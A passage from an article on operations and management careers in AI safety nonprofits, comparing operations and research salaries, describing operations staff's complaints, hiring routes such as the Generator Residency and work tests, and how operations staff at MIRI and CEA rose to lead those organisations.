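| FAR.AI, department heads | *Head of People*, $150,000–200,000 (August 2026) | *Head of Engineering (Research)*, $200,000–350,000 (April 2026) | 75% |
| FAR.AI, middle level | *Business Operations Manager*, $105,000–145,000 (April 2026) | Research Engineer, $100,000–190,000 (May 2026) | 31% |
| METR | Director of Operations, $296,464–340,934 (April 2026) | Member of Technical Staff, $285,548–503,116 (June 2026) | 48% |
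| Redwood Research | People Operations Lead, $200,000–250,000 (2026) | Empirical Researcher, $350,000–850,000 (2026) | 240% |
| Apollo Research | Security Operations Engineer, £70,000–105,000 (June 2026) | Research scientist or engineer, £100,000–200,000 (undated) | 90% |
| MATS | Operations Generalist, about $83,000–110,000 (April 2025) | Research Manager, about $100,000–171,000 (April 2025) | 55% |

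The research job has the higher maximum salary at all five organisations, but not always the higher minimum. METR's director of operations starts on slightly more than its researchers, and FAR.AI's business operations manager starts on slightly more than its research engineers. At Redwood, though, the lowest-paid researcher would earn $100,000 more than the best-paid people operations lead.

These percentages are not an estimate of the pay gap across the field, because only FAR.AI's department heads are a close match. METR has merged its research vacancies into one notice, so a single range covers people at very different levels. Apollo's operations job requires an engineer, and MATS's research managers don't direct anyone's research. The copies of METR's operations notice also differ, and one from May gives $285,000 to $335,000. Advertised pay may differ from what people receive, particularly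 at the top, since METR said it was open to paying exceptional researchers much more than the stated maximum.

US tax filings would be a useful check because they record actual pay. However, a nonprofit's annual return, Form 990, lists pay by name only for officers, key employees and the five highest-paid other staff who earn more than $100,000. At a research nonprofit, most of those five are likely to be researchers. The form would usually show a chief operating officer's pay but not an office manager's. The filings also come out a year or more late, which matters when salaries rise as quickly as METR's have.

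In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 and its head of operations $209,000 to $276,000. The research maximum was 32% higher, compared with 48% higher in 2026. The gap may have widened, but the job titles changed between those years, and METR's 2024 job notice for a *Head of People* had a maximum of $315,000, 14% below the researchers'.

### Does lower pay mean less respect?

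Researchers can earn a lot elsewhere. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) offered $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". A nonprofit that paid researchers the same as recruiters would probably lose many of its researchers, however much its leaders respected recruiters.

Pay for other jobs supports this explanation. In September 2026 METR advertised for someone to protect the confidential information that AI companies share with it, at $402,048 to $578,583 a year, according to METR's *Chief Information Security Officer*. Both ends of that range are well above those for its researchers. Redwood offered an IT systems administrator $50,000 more than its people operations lead, although both jobs were open to people with one to nine years of experience. Neither the security chief nor the IT administrator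 does research, but technology companies compete for both.

The market explains why researchers and operations staff earn different salaries, but an employer can still treat the two groups unequally. Suppose a researcher who could earn $500,000 at an AI company accepts $400,000 from a nonprofit, and a head of people who could earn $250,000 elsewhere accepts $200,000. Both give up a fifth of their pay. If the nonprofit had offered the head of people $150,000, they would have had to give up two-fifths and could reasonably have felt less valued. AI safety organisations do not seem to have published figures on what their staff could earn elsewhere.

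University pay scales can produce this kind of unequal sacrifice by accident. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge told 80,000 Hours that a project manager there needs roughly the same skills as one in business, but that the university fixes the salary. The centre therefore struggled to hire people of the right calibre, and relied on candidates who cared enough about the research to accept lower pay.

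### What operations staff complained about

In April 2022 operations staff from roughly eight to 12 effective altruism organisations met to list the problems with their jobs. The notes, *Some problems in operations at EA orgs*, group the problems under four themes: poor systems for keeping and sharing knowledge, unrealistic expectations, bad delegation and lack of respect.

The participants thought colleagues assumed that operations staff's time was worth less than their own. Some people expected operations staff to satisfy their very specific preferences so that they could be more productive. Some participants were not invited to staff retreats. Others said they got recognition only when something went wrong, or that employers assumed they had no interest in or knowledge of the organisation's subject. One group said that researchers did not respect non-technical staff.

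They also felt left out of decisions. Participants twice mentioned a lack of influence, and twice a lack of any overview of their organisation's strategy. Excluding them can waste money as well as hurt feelings. If leaders decide in February to run a fellowship in London in June, but don't tell the operations manager until April, there may not be time to get visas for everyone. An operations manager at the first meeting could have pointed this out.

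The complaints about delegation were partly about boredom. Participants described refilling the coffee and drinks as "sisyphean", and one drew Sisyphus pushing his rock up a hill. They also had to "translate" emails for busier colleagues. They said some tasks would have been quicker for the delegator to do, even accounting for the delegator's time being worth more.

For example, suppose a researcher's time costs $200 an hour and an assistant's costs $70. If the researcher takes ten minutes to book a train, that costs $33. If the researcher instead spends five minutes explaining the trip, and the assistant spends 20 minutes checking preferences and booking it, the cost is $40. Delegating becomes cheaper once the assistant knows the researcher's preferences and needs no explanation. An organisation that treats operations time as nearly free will not notice when delegating costs more.

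This is weak evidence of how common the problems are. The organisers did not ask participants to vote on every point, and their tallies are estimates. People who build the effective altruism community were overrepresented, and the meeting was called to find problems. Participants raised lack of respect three times and problems with processes and systems four times. The organisers accepted that other employers might be no better. The notes are over four years old, and most AI safety organisations have since changed a great deal.

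Some rules that seem to reflect the lower status of operations staff have other explanations. In a general application form first posted in 2023 and still in its job feed in June 2026, METR said technical staff could work from home some days and did not entirely rule out remote work. For operations jobs, it expected to consider only people who could work in person, and it saw only a small chance of sponsoring visas for non-technical staff. But someone has to be in the office to run it, and the main American visa for skilled workers is for jobs that normally require a specialised degree. When METR advertised an operations job in 2024, it said visas were especially difficult to get for such jobs, but that it would make every effort to get one.

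### Senior jobs that put good candidates off

An anonymous manager who had run teams of more than 20 people described being approached for senior operations jobs in the movement, such as chief operating officer and head of special projects. Many of the job descriptions were so unappealing that the manager never applied. In some, more than half of the job was putting processes in place. In others, the new hire was meant to free the existing leaders to do the strategic work, which the manager read as "do all the tasks that we don't like".

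In one conversation, a hiring manager more or less said that because the candidate was not technical, they would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions. The candidate's reputation would still depend on how those decisions turned out. The manager thought a good senior operations person is mainly useful for other things, such as setting priorities, arguing for dropping a colleague's favourite project, building a healthy culture and dealing with outside partners.

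This is one person's experience, and the manager conceded that the criticism might not apply to 90% of job descriptions. Small organisations also need processes, and an employer with 15 staff and no expense system can't honestly promise a chief operating officer a year of strategy work. But the account suggests why employers may wrongly conclude that strong candidates are scarce. Strong candidates who dislike the job description never apply, so the employer sees only weak applications.

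Some recent job descriptions give operations leaders a larger advisory role. METR wanted its director of operations to be a trusted adviser to the chief executive, Beth Barnes, on both strategy and daily decisions. FAR.AI expects its head of people to advise the chief executive and president on organising staff and planning for succession. Outsiders can't check whether these executives listen to the people they hire.

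### Why research ranks higher

Operations staff get little credit for good work because it is hard to see. According to 80,000 Hours, people take operations for granted when it goes well, but mistakes are obvious and annoy everyone. Researchers tend to be remembered for their best results instead. A researcher who fails at four projects and succeeds brilliantly at the fifth has had a good few years, but a finance manager who pays everyone correctly four months out of five will probably lose the job. Mistakes in operations can also be harder to undo, which an American naval reservist working in military operations gave as one reason the job is so demanding.

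The benefits of operations work are also indirect. A paper has its author's name on it, but nobody can identify which parts of it depended on the office internet working. This can make operations staff doubt the worth of their work, and it makes asking for a raise harder.

Another likely cause is the kind of people the field attracts. 80,000 Hours thinks that effective altruism appeals more to researchers, philosophers and software engineers than to people who are good at operations. AI safety probably leans further towards research, since its training programmes offer many more places to researchers. People tend to admire those who succeed at what they once wanted to do themselves. A newcomer who spent two years trying to become a researcher may see an operations job as second best.

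The name of the job seems to matter too. One member of the movement noticed that people often said they wanted to do "community building" but had no interest in operations, although this person estimated that operations makes up at least half the work of starting a community organisation. The same person looked up the backgrounds of about 15 operations staff at leading organisations and found that around half had engineering degrees or had worked as engineers. The sample is small and limited to one person's acquaintances, but it is evidence against the idea that people work in operations because they can't do technical work.

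Researchers also have clearer credentials. They compete for grades, degrees and publications from an early age, whereas few people ever compare their skill at running an event with anyone else's. Caitlin Elizondo of the Centre for Effective Altruism told 80,000 Hours that this is why people who are skilled at operations often don't notice it. Mac Aulay had attributed this to the work feeling obvious. Malo Bourgon of MIRI had noticed that people skilled at operations tended to see the work as replaceable and "a little bit second-tier", a view he thought was very wrong. If his observation is right, part of the low status comes from operations staff themselves. The low status may also sustain itself, because talented people who expect little recognition choose other jobs and leave fewer impressive examples for others to follow.

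Donors may also contribute. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard, 2009) argues that donors expect unrealistically low overheads, meaning spending on administration and fundraising instead of programmes. Nonprofits respond by spending too little on overheads and reporting even less than they spend, which convinces donors that such low figures are normal. A nonprofit in this cycle would have trouble justifying a second accountant, especially a well-paid one.

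Pressure to keep administrative costs low probably explains little about why AI safety organisations value operations less than research. A commenter on the 2022 notes, who worked in operations at a large effective altruism organisation, pointed out that Charity Navigator, a site that rates American charities, had scored them on their administrative costs. The commenter thought this pushed charities to give managers the paperwork, and that effective altruism organisations were under less of this pressure. AI safety nonprofits depend largely on a few big donors who can look at what an organisation achieves, and some of those donors, such as BERI's, pay for operations directly. The pressure could grow if the organisations came to rely on many small donors.

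All these causes are plausible, but nobody has tested how much each contributes. Visibility, credentials and the field's preference for research fit the complaints best, since they could lower the status of operations even where it is well paid.

### Is research simply worth more?

Another explanation is that the ranking is fair. A few discoveries may be worth more than all ordinary research combined, which would justify spending heavily to attract people who might make one. Pay ranges suggest that employers think researchers vary far more in value than operations staff. Redwood's maximum salary for a researcher is 2.4 times its minimum, compared with 1.25 times for a people operations lead. At METR the ratios are about 1.8 and 1.15. The research ranges could also be wider because those job adverts cover more levels of seniority.

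If that is right, it justifies very high pay for the best researchers, but does much less to justify it for researchers in general. Suppose nine of an organisation's ten researchers produce one unit of value each and the tenth produces 91, for a total of 100. An operations manager who raises everyone's output by 5% adds five units, as much as five of the ordinary researchers produce. Most of that gain comes from the top researcher. Large differences between researchers also make good operations work more valuable, provided the work helps the best researchers. In practice, nobody knows beforehand who the best researchers will be, and the 5% is a guess.

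80,000 Hours also disputes the idea that operations staff vary little, but it cites only managers' opinions, and neither side has measured the variation.

Employers might also pay less for some operations jobs because those jobs are easier to refill. This applies to most hard operations jobs, but not to senior ones that need knowledge of the field. Employers can also make a job replaceable by how they design it. If a capable person spends most of the week on tasks any contractor could do, the organisation will lose little when that person leaves, and may wrongly conclude that operations staff matter little.

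Market salaries, rare discoveries and the ease of replacing someone are reasons to pay people differently, but they don't explain why operations staff should miss the retreat. An extra place costs the same for an office manager as for a researcher.

### What could organisations change?

The participants in the 2022 meeting suggested inviting operations staff to retreats, dinners and decision meetings. This seems the most useful of their ideas because it takes little time and addresses the complaint directly. Not everyone has to attend everything. In an organisation of 30, adding the head of operations to a weekly one-hour leadership meeting would take about 50 hours of their time a year, and one badly planned event can waste more than that.

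They also wanted the power to refuse unreasonable requests. One commenter recommended asking how urgent a new task is and what can wait a week or two if it goes first. The commenter's team shares a weekly list of its current requests with colleagues. Anyone who has to read the list before adding to it may decide to do a small task, such as booking a train, themselves.

Tracking the hours that operations staff save is a more doubtful suggestion. It would make some invisible work visible, but it would reward quick chores over preventing disasters, because nobody can count the hours that prevention saves. Another suggestion, a day of appreciation, would cost almost nothing. It may please people who already feel included, but would probably irritate those who are left out of meetings the rest of the year.

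Giving dull tasks to contractors could make permanent jobs more interesting. But people at the same meeting said that contractors had little job security and poor benefits, and always felt on trial. Some did not know whether they were allowed to join the operations staff's chat channel. If an employer gives the coffee orders to a contractor without dealing with these problems, it only passes the low status on to the contractor.

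80,000 Hours recommends higher pay for operations staff, but it is hard to tell whether any organisation has tried this. METR, for example, advertised a director of operations post at $257,000 to $296,464 in September 2025, and a copy of the notice from April 2026 had a range about 15% higher. However, its research pay seems to have risen almost as much. The research stream lead post it advertised in late 2025 had a maximum of $450,000, and the maximum in its 2026 notice for technical staff is about 12% higher. METR probably raised salaries generally rather than rewarding operations in particular.

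METR had advertised the operations post since August 2025, with a $10,000 bonus for anyone who referred the successful candidate. By June 2026 it was no longer in METR's job feed. METR may have filled it or given up, and job boards can leave old notices online, so this is weak evidence of whether higher pay attracted anyone. MATS offered community managers $44 to $58 an hour in both April 2025 and September 2026, as listed in 80,000 Hours' *MATS Research*, so higher pay for operations is not yet universal.

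For senior jobs, the anonymous manager advised employers to work out what their leaders are bad at before writing the job description, and to say plainly if the job consists of basic tasks. Employers could also name two or three decisions that the new hire will make alone. They could ask strong candidates who drop out why they did, since application figures don't include them. Pineapple Operations, a project that supported operations staff in the movement, planned to publish answers to common questions so that candidates and employers would know what to expect.

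An employee of Rethink Priorities, who was advertising operations jobs there at the time, reported that it had made several changes to reduce the strain on its operations team, and that nobody had left the team and its members were quite happy. This is the closest thing to a tested remedy, but there is no comparison with the team before the changes or with other organisations. A training programme with several cohorts a year could run a better test with little effort. It could ask its operations staff anonymously whether they had enough say in decisions, include them in planning the next cohort from the start, and then ask again.

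## How do people get a first job in operations or management?

People most often get into operations work through someone who already works in AI safety. In the spring 2026 interviews, in which two aspiring generalists asked employers how they hired, four of the seven respondents said that personal connections were their most common source of staff, and two others implied it. These connections included people the employer already knew and approached directly, people recommended by a departing colleague, and people met at a conference.

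Seven people are too few to show what share of jobs are filled this way. One staff member at the Generator Residency had the impression that most vacant generalist jobs do appear on job boards and LinkedIn. An employer could still fill an advertised job with someone a colleague recommended.

### Why applications tell employers less

A long written application used to show that a candidate could think clearly and wanted the job. Language models now let anyone produce one in minutes, so receiving many applications no longer means that many people are seriously interested. In a later round of interviews, recruiters described CVs that matched the job description too exactly to be believable. Reported reading times ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes per candidate. At five minutes each, 500 applications take about 42 hours to read, and a recommendation from a trusted colleague saves most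 of that time.

This makes it harder for outsiders to get noticed. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions about which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had joined and whether they knew the field's vocabulary. Candidates gain that experience and vocabulary by already being in the community. Several people told someone with more than 20 years in public health that former government staff were too rigid for AI safety, although that person's work had mostly meant making decisions with too little information.

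Even a distant connection can help. A grantmaker at a traditional foundation saw a Coefficient Giving vacancy on LinkedIn and wrote to a college classmate who worked there. Coefficient Giving rejected the application, but the classmate had also sent links to career advisers, which led the applicant to a BlueDot Impact course. The applicant doubted that any of this would have happened without the classmate, and suggested that employers put such links in their rejection letters, as some already do.

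### What a search looks like

One of the two interviewers had spent his career setting up finance, sales and other departments in architecture and IT consultancy firms. He began looking for work in AI safety full-time in July 2025. Between 12 August and 17 September he found 25 posts that suited his skills on four job boards. At that rate he would have needed four to five months to reach his target of 100.

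Applying to all 100 jobs, at four hours each, would take him 400 hours. If 300 people apply for each job and all have the same chance, he would have about a 28% chance of at least one offer. If his chance at each job were one in 100, that would rise to about 63%. These estimates assume that the results of his applications are independent, but an applicant who lacks something every employer wants will fail 100 times for the same reason.

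Finding volunteer work was no easier. In the month to 21 October he found 14 opportunities where he might have added something, but only five of the organisers had asked for help. Three of those five involved building an organisation, and nobody was yet running any of the three projects. He also found six fellowships for people who did not want to be researchers. He already had a fairly concrete project proposal, and he applied to four and got into one.

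People with more experience have struggled too. In the later interviews, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. One was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Seven of the 18 job-seekers interviewed could no longer keep up the effort, and five had started their own projects instead. Most of the job-seekers came forward after reading the interviewers' first article, about how hard it was to get in, so people who moved easily are probably missing from the sample. The interviewers did not separate those who had found a job from those who were still looking.

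Money affects who can keep trying to get a first job. Three interviewees said they could afford the career change but knew others who could not. Three had won career-transition grants or paid fellowships.

### Student groups, events and short contracts

The usual route for young people has been to run a university AI safety group well and hope to be hired by a training organisation. Helena Tran, for example, founded the group at the University of California, Irvine, and later ran the Generator Residency at Constellation, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, BlueDot Impact's notice for a panel on getting into the field. Some jobs almost require this experience. Kairos expected the strongest candidates for *Head of Groups*, a senior post that closed to applications in September 2026, to already know the student group community well.

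Running a student group is a good trial of operations or management work because it produces results that an employer can check. An organiser has to find speakers, spend a small budget and persuade busy students to come back each week. The best question to ask a referee may be whether the group survived after the organiser graduated, which shows whether they built something that could run without them.

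This route is becoming more crowded. Kairos (2026) reports that its fellowship for group organisers grew from 15 people a semester to more than 100. Most organisers want to be researchers, so fewer of them compete for these jobs. Kairos also plans to fund regional organisers who would each serve several groups. Even so, there will be far more former organisers than jobs running programmes.

Events offer a shorter test. 80,000 Hours says people commonly enter operations by volunteering at an Effective Altruism Global conference, one of the movement's main gatherings. A volunteer who calmly finds a new room for a speaker shows several potential employers how they handle problems, which a CV can't do.

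Short contracts can work the same way. Carrick Flynn flew from the United States on four days' notice to spend three weeks as a temporary office manager at the Future of Humanity Institute. About two years later he was assistant director of its AI governance centre. Flynn told 80,000 Hours that his case was probably not typical, because he already had a strong CV. He was also free to travel at short notice for a job that might not last. Short contracts suit people with savings or a job to return to, and it helps to ask at the start who will decide on an extension and when.

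### Start-ups and other nonprofits

Among jobs outside the field, 80,000 Hours most recommends operations at a promising start-up with ten to 100 staff. Smaller companies often have no time to train anyone, while jobs at larger ones become too specialised. Someone who joins a start-up at 20 people and leaves at 60 has seen its improvised systems fail and helped replace them, which is the experience a growing AI safety nonprofit needs. 80,000 Hours ranks consulting and professional services lower, and operations at large traditional companies lower still.

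In the spring interviews, the respondent with the most direct hiring experience preferred candidates from other nonprofits. Nonprofit staff already know about grant conditions, reporting deadlines and irregular income. This preference and the advice on start-ups suit different jobs. Someone who has tracked restricted grants at a charity is well prepared to manage an AI safety organisation's budget, while someone from a start-up is probably better prepared to hire 20 people in a year.

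Two of the other speakers on BlueDot Impact's panel came from such backgrounds. Joping Chai had worked for BCG X, Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division before joining Apollo Research as people and operations manager. Yordanos Asmare had spent more than a decade recruiting and running operations for start-ups, investors and charities before leading people operations at FAR.AI. The organisers chose them because they had succeeded, so their careers show that this route is possible but not how often it works.

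### The Generator Residency and other fellowships

The Generator Residency is the largest attempt so far to offer generalists an equivalent of a research fellowship. Kairos and Constellation designed it for 15 to 30 people and ran it in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents received $6,000 a month plus housing and travel, so people without savings could take part.

Residents were to spend the first few weeks meeting people in the field and writing project pitches, then carry out their projects alone or in small groups, with a budget and advice from experienced staff. The organisers suggested projects such as running a specialist conference, building hiring systems for two or three small organisations, or testing a fund for researchers' computing costs. They said projects would last about three months, but the whole residency lasted less than 11 weeks, so a full project was realistic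 only for the selected residents who could stay for another three months.

The organisers hoped that within 12 months most residents who wanted a job would be working full-time at an organisation they considered impactful. That period ends in August 2027, and there seem to be no published placement figures yet.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, an update written before the programme ended, describes the first cohort's work. Two residents organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering AI safety. Another interviewed more than ten managers in the field and turned their problems into a course on managing people. Others did work close to an ordinary job, such as recruiting for METR or serving as chief of staff to someone founding an organisation. These placements may be the most useful for getting hired, because the employer sees the resident's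 work every day.

One resident worked on Talent Commons, a database in which programmes share information about applicants and participants who agree to it. Kairos has since made it the first big task of a new team. The database could replace some private referrals by letting recruiters find good candidates without knowing anyone who has met them. But it will mostly help people who have already applied to a programme or job in the field.

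Even good placement figures would be hard to interpret, because some residents already had a record in the field, including a co-president of Stanford's AI safety group, and might have found jobs anyway. Kairos says it has trained more than 1,200 people, and it has identified around 80 who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. That is roughly 7%, but Kairos calls the count conservative and many participants are still students. The count also includes researchers.

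The residency seems likely to continue, because in September the *Opportunities Board*, a list of jobs run by the effective altruism movement, carried an advert for a head of Generator to run each round from recruitment to placement. MATS has also decided to launch a track for founders and field-builders, and Constellation includes field-building in its Astra Fellowship. Gen Stream, a one-week programme in London, is a smaller commitment. Participants try several kinds of generalist work and leave with an assessed sample of their work.

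### How a work test works

Respondents in the spring interviews disagreed about what to look for in generalists, but for operations jobs most relied on a work test, a sample task that shows what a candidate can do. To build one, an employer picks a few decisions that the job regularly involves, writes the documents a candidate would need to make those decisions, and decides what a good answer contains before reading any answers.

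For example, an organisation hiring an events manager might give candidates two hours to check a workshop budget, prioritise six messages and reply to the one from the director. The three-day workshop is for 30 people and takes place in six weeks, with a budget of $45,000. The venue costs $12,000, meals cost $90 per person a day, everyone needs three hotel nights at $180, and 20 people need flights at $600. The director wants to invite five more people, a participant needs a letter for a visa application, and the venue is asking for a deposit by tomorrow. The other three messages can wait.

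The costs total $48,300, so the workshop is already $3,300 over budget. Five more guests would add $4,050, or $7,050 if they all flew. A good candidate sends the visa letter straight away, because a delay can't be fixed later. They also check whether the deposit is refundable before paying it, and offer the director a choice between a shorter guest list, a cheaper hotel and a bigger budget. A weaker candidate agrees to the five extra guests in a friendly reply.

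The test measures arithmetic, prioritisation and writing. It reveals little about whether the person will still be reliable eight months into the job, or would have noticed the budget problem without being asked to check. A candidate can also give the whole task to a chatbot. Employers can allow this, as Gen Stream does by including Claude among the tools for its work trial. They can then change a number during a call and ask the candidate how that affects the answer. Employers can also test the wrong skills. One interviewee described a test that focused on different skills from those emphasised in the job description.

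Longer trials reveal more about applicants but exclude more people. Kairos chose its head of groups using a form, a short call, a paid task of one and a half to three hours, an interview, reference checks and a paid three-day trial. A finalist would spend around 28 hours on the process, 24 of them in the trial, assuming eight-hour days. Because the trial comes last, most applicants never have to do it, but finalists with full-time jobs still have to find three days. In-person trials also require travel and sometimes a visa.

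### Signs of fit

80,000 Hours asked successful operations staff which traits distinguish people who are good at the work. The table pairs some of these traits with evidence an applicant could offer.

| Sign of fit | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Fixes inefficient processes without being asked | A change made in an earlier job, and the time or errors it saved |
| Foresees steps that others miss | The plan for an event, including what went wrong |
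| Reliable with details | A referee who stopped checking their work |
| Stays calm | What they did when a speaker or venue cancelled |
| Learns rules and software quickly | A regulation they had to master, and whom they asked for help |
| Turns down requests tactfully | A senior colleague they refused who still recommends them |

Flynn put reliability first, and would take ten slow, steady people over one fast worker who drops tasks. Mac Aulay thought initiative mattered more than being organised, so would probably choose differently. Which quality should come first depends on the job, since payroll needs someone reliable and a new programme needs someone who will start without instructions. Kairos, for example, advertised for a founding generalist to come up with ideas, test them and expand the ones that worked.

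Having done some operations work is better evidence of fit than liking the idea of it. 80,000 Hours finds that people often wrongly assume they would be bad at operations, and that some come to enjoy it only after starting. It suggests that applicants ask people who hire for several kinds of job to compare them with other candidates.

### Join early or get experience first?

80,000 Hours favours joining an AI safety organisation directly if possible. Staff at these organisations make decisions using rough numerical estimates and give each other blunt feedback, which few corporate jobs teach. It is also hard to meet people in the field from outside, and growing organisations promote people quickly. However, moving from operations into research usually doesn't work, so an operations job is a poor way in for aspiring researchers.

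Kairos used to think its most promising early-career participants would take one to three years to have an impact, but now estimates five to nine months. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI within a few years has good reason not to spend two of those years at a start-up. But the estimate covers only the participants Kairos considers most promising, and most of its participants train in research. Urgency also doesn't help a finance manager learn to handle an audit any faster.

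The main drawback of joining early is that there may be nobody to learn from. One respondent in the spring interviews described operations run by people with no background in the field, whose work needed correcting and who then needed extra training. A graduate who becomes the only operations person in a group of six may spend a year repeating mistakes that a competent manager would have pointed out in a week. At a start-up of 40, the same graduate would have such a manager and could later apply for the senior jobs that AI safety organisations find hardest to fill.

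An applicant with an offer should therefore ask who will manage them and whether that person has done the work before. If the manager has, joining early is probably better. An applicant still waiting for an offer is better off working at a start-up or charity than doing a string of unpaid projects. The job also leaves weekends free to volunteer at a conference where a future employer may be short of help.

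## How do operations staff come to lead organisations?

Operations staff who come to lead an organisation have usually done much of the leader's job before they get the title. Malo Bourgon took 11 years to become MIRI's leader, while Tara Mac Aulay took only about two at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Both are among four examples of rapid promotion in 80,000 Hours' career guide, which recommends operations work. The guide doesn't include a count of operations staff who were not promoted.

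### Malo Bourgon at MIRI

Bourgon joined MIRI in early 2012, shortly after a master's degree in engineering. He coordinated its first research workshops and set up the process for getting visas for overseas staff. He also planned MIRI's part in SV Gives, a one-day fundraising event in 2014. According to MIRI, it raised $171,575, including at least $61,330 from outside the usual donors.

MIRI (2016) announced on 30 March that Bourgon was its new COO. He would supervise the operations team, manage the finances and help the executive director, Nate Soares, with strategy and outreach. By then he had begun to represent MIRI in meetings with philanthropic organisations, government agencies and AI companies.

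Soares had risen much faster, from research fellow to executive director in little over a year. He wrote in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* that it was his first professional leadership role.

Over the next seven years, Bourgon took on more and more of what the head of an organisation normally does. In February 2023 MIRI tried out a new leadership structure, which it made official in June. Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder whose views already carried great weight, became chair of the board. Alex Vermeer, a university friend of Bourgon's who was already running the operations team, became COO. Jimmy Rintjema, who had joined in 2015 and gradually taken over staff matters and finance, became chief financial officer.

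Soares told MIRI's supporters that the change was largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", but he also cited low morale and said that growing public concern about AI had created political opportunities he thought Bourgon was better placed to use. Bourgon said that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they had been most optimistic about, and that he himself was stronger at some parts of leading people. MIRI therefore promoted its COO when it needed management and outreach more than before.

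In his *Written statement* (2023) that November, Bourgon presented MIRI's perspective to a US Senate forum on AI. His *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) explained the organisation's turn towards policy and outreach. One reader welcomed the change but wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could adapt.

Bourgon gained only partial control. He answered to a board that included Soares and Yudkowsky but not him. The three also disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget for it. MIRI's *Malo Bourgon* still listed him as chief executive in August 2026.

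### Two promotions at the Centre for Effective Altruism

Mac Aulay had shown a talent for operations long before she joined CEA. According to podcast notes from 80,000 Hours, she cut staff costs by 30% in her first job, at a chain restaurant when she was 15, and the company sent her to overhaul dozens of failing stores when she was 16. Few people start an operations job with a record like that, so the speed of her promotion is a poor guide to what most others can expect.

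She came to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2015 to manage operations. In July 2016 CEA announced that she would stay on as COO and also lead its community and outreach division. By October 2017 she was chief executive. Her predecessor, the philosopher William MacAskill, wrote in *CEA update October 2017* (2017) that she had been setting CEA's direction and managing its team for many months. He became president and focused on academia, the media and wealthy individuals.

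Mac Aulay left the following spring to work on a new project. Her successor, Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, had been the marketing and communications manager until August 2017. She then managed the community team, became COO in February 2018 and chief executive in May. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Larissa Hesketh-Rowe is the new CEO of CEA* (2018), she too had already been doing the job for several months.

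Hesketh-Rowe stepped down as chief executive in February 2019, after nine months. In *Announcing a change of leadership at CEA* (2019), the Centre for Effective Altruism said it had heard "nothing but praise" for her work as COO, and called the chief executive's job incredibly challenging. It said that she, the trustees and the managers had agreed on her departure, but did not say what had gone wrong. She may have lacked something the job required, or taken over at a bad time, since CEA was going through significant change.

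The interim head, Max Dalton, came from the content team. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later made him its permanent executive director, and he stepped down in 2023. The search committee considered hundreds of possible candidates for the role, and in December CEA announced Zachary Robinson as his successor. According to CEA's *Zachary Robinson will be CEA’s next CEO* (2023), the board members had worked with Robinson at Effective Ventures US, one of the two charities whose boards oversaw CEA.

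### Other careers

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went from project manager to executive director in about three years, but he was also a trained researcher. He became an academic project manager at Oxford in September 2011, while finishing a PhD in genome evolution, and executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in October 2014. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, he says that the full-time staff of the Future of Humanity Institute grew from five to 16 while he was effectively its deputy director, and that he led successful bids for more than £6 million in funding, there and elsewhere. These are his own claims, and many people contribute to a successful grant.

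He continued to do research throughout, publishing a paper on past predictions about AI as well as work on genetics. He was later the Cambridge centre's acting director from 2021 to 2023, and now directs a programme on AI risk and governance, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

Kyle Scott started as a personal assistant at FHI and became a manager at BERI. According to METR's *Kyle Scott*, he then led METR's operations team, which he has since left. Carrick Flynn went from temporary office manager to assistant director of FHI's AI governance centre, where he managed research. Both gained real responsibility, but neither is an example of operations staff running a whole organisation.

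A more recent example is Julie Guirado, who became executive director of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that works on the harms of social media and AI, after serving as its COO. According to the Center's page *Julie Guirado*, she led finance and operations teams at several organisations before joining. As COO she also helped connect the Center's publicity with its work on policy and lawsuits.

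### How the promotions happen

Growth creates jobs that staff can be promoted into. By October 2017 CEA had hired enough people that Mac Aulay needed another layer of managers, so CEA divided its staff into five teams. Hesketh-Rowe led one of them and was COO four months later.

Operations staff have far fewer chances of promotion at an organisation that has stopped growing. Suppose it has a COO and seven other operations staff, and the COO leaves every five years. Even if it always promotes from within, only one of the seven becomes COO in that time. If the same organisation doubles in size and needs new heads of finance, recruiting and events, three of the seven could be promoted within a year.

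Staff can also take over parts of their boss's job. Bourgon told 80,000 Hours that he was always trying to take what work he could from Soares, while MIRI's office manager was trying to take all of Bourgon's. An operations manager might draft the annual budget one year for the executive director to correct, draft it the next year for the director simply to approve, and present it to the board the year after that. This works only if the boss wants to give the work away. Soares did, and said that having Bourgon as COO would give him more time for strategy, recruiting, fundraising and research.

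The drawback is that the title and authority come late. MIRI and CEA described their three promotions from COO to chief executive partly as recognition of work the person was already doing. Bourgon said that while he ran much of MIRI day to day, Soares was still in charge and so still had a large influence on its culture. Someone taking over a superior's duties should ask early on when the organisation will review their title, pay and decision-making authority.

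Operations jobs also give people a view of the whole organisation. Someone who handles budgets, hiring and contracts knows which projects are overspending, which teams are struggling to hire and when grants end. 80,000 Hours argues that this knowledge, and the relationships that come with it, prepare people for more central posts. However, some operations staff complained in 2022 that they were left out of strategy meetings, and staff in that position know what projects cost but don't hear why leaders chose them.

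The five people who came to lead organisations had all done more than internal administration. Mac Aulay and Hesketh-Rowe had run community work, Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised grants, Bourgon had met funders and officials, and Guirado had worked on communications. Vermeer and Rintjema, whose announced duties were mainly internal, became COO and chief financial officer. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence, or leaders may have given external work to people they already planned to promote. An ambitious operations manager would still probably benefit from asking to run a programme or look after a donor.

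### What holds operations staff back

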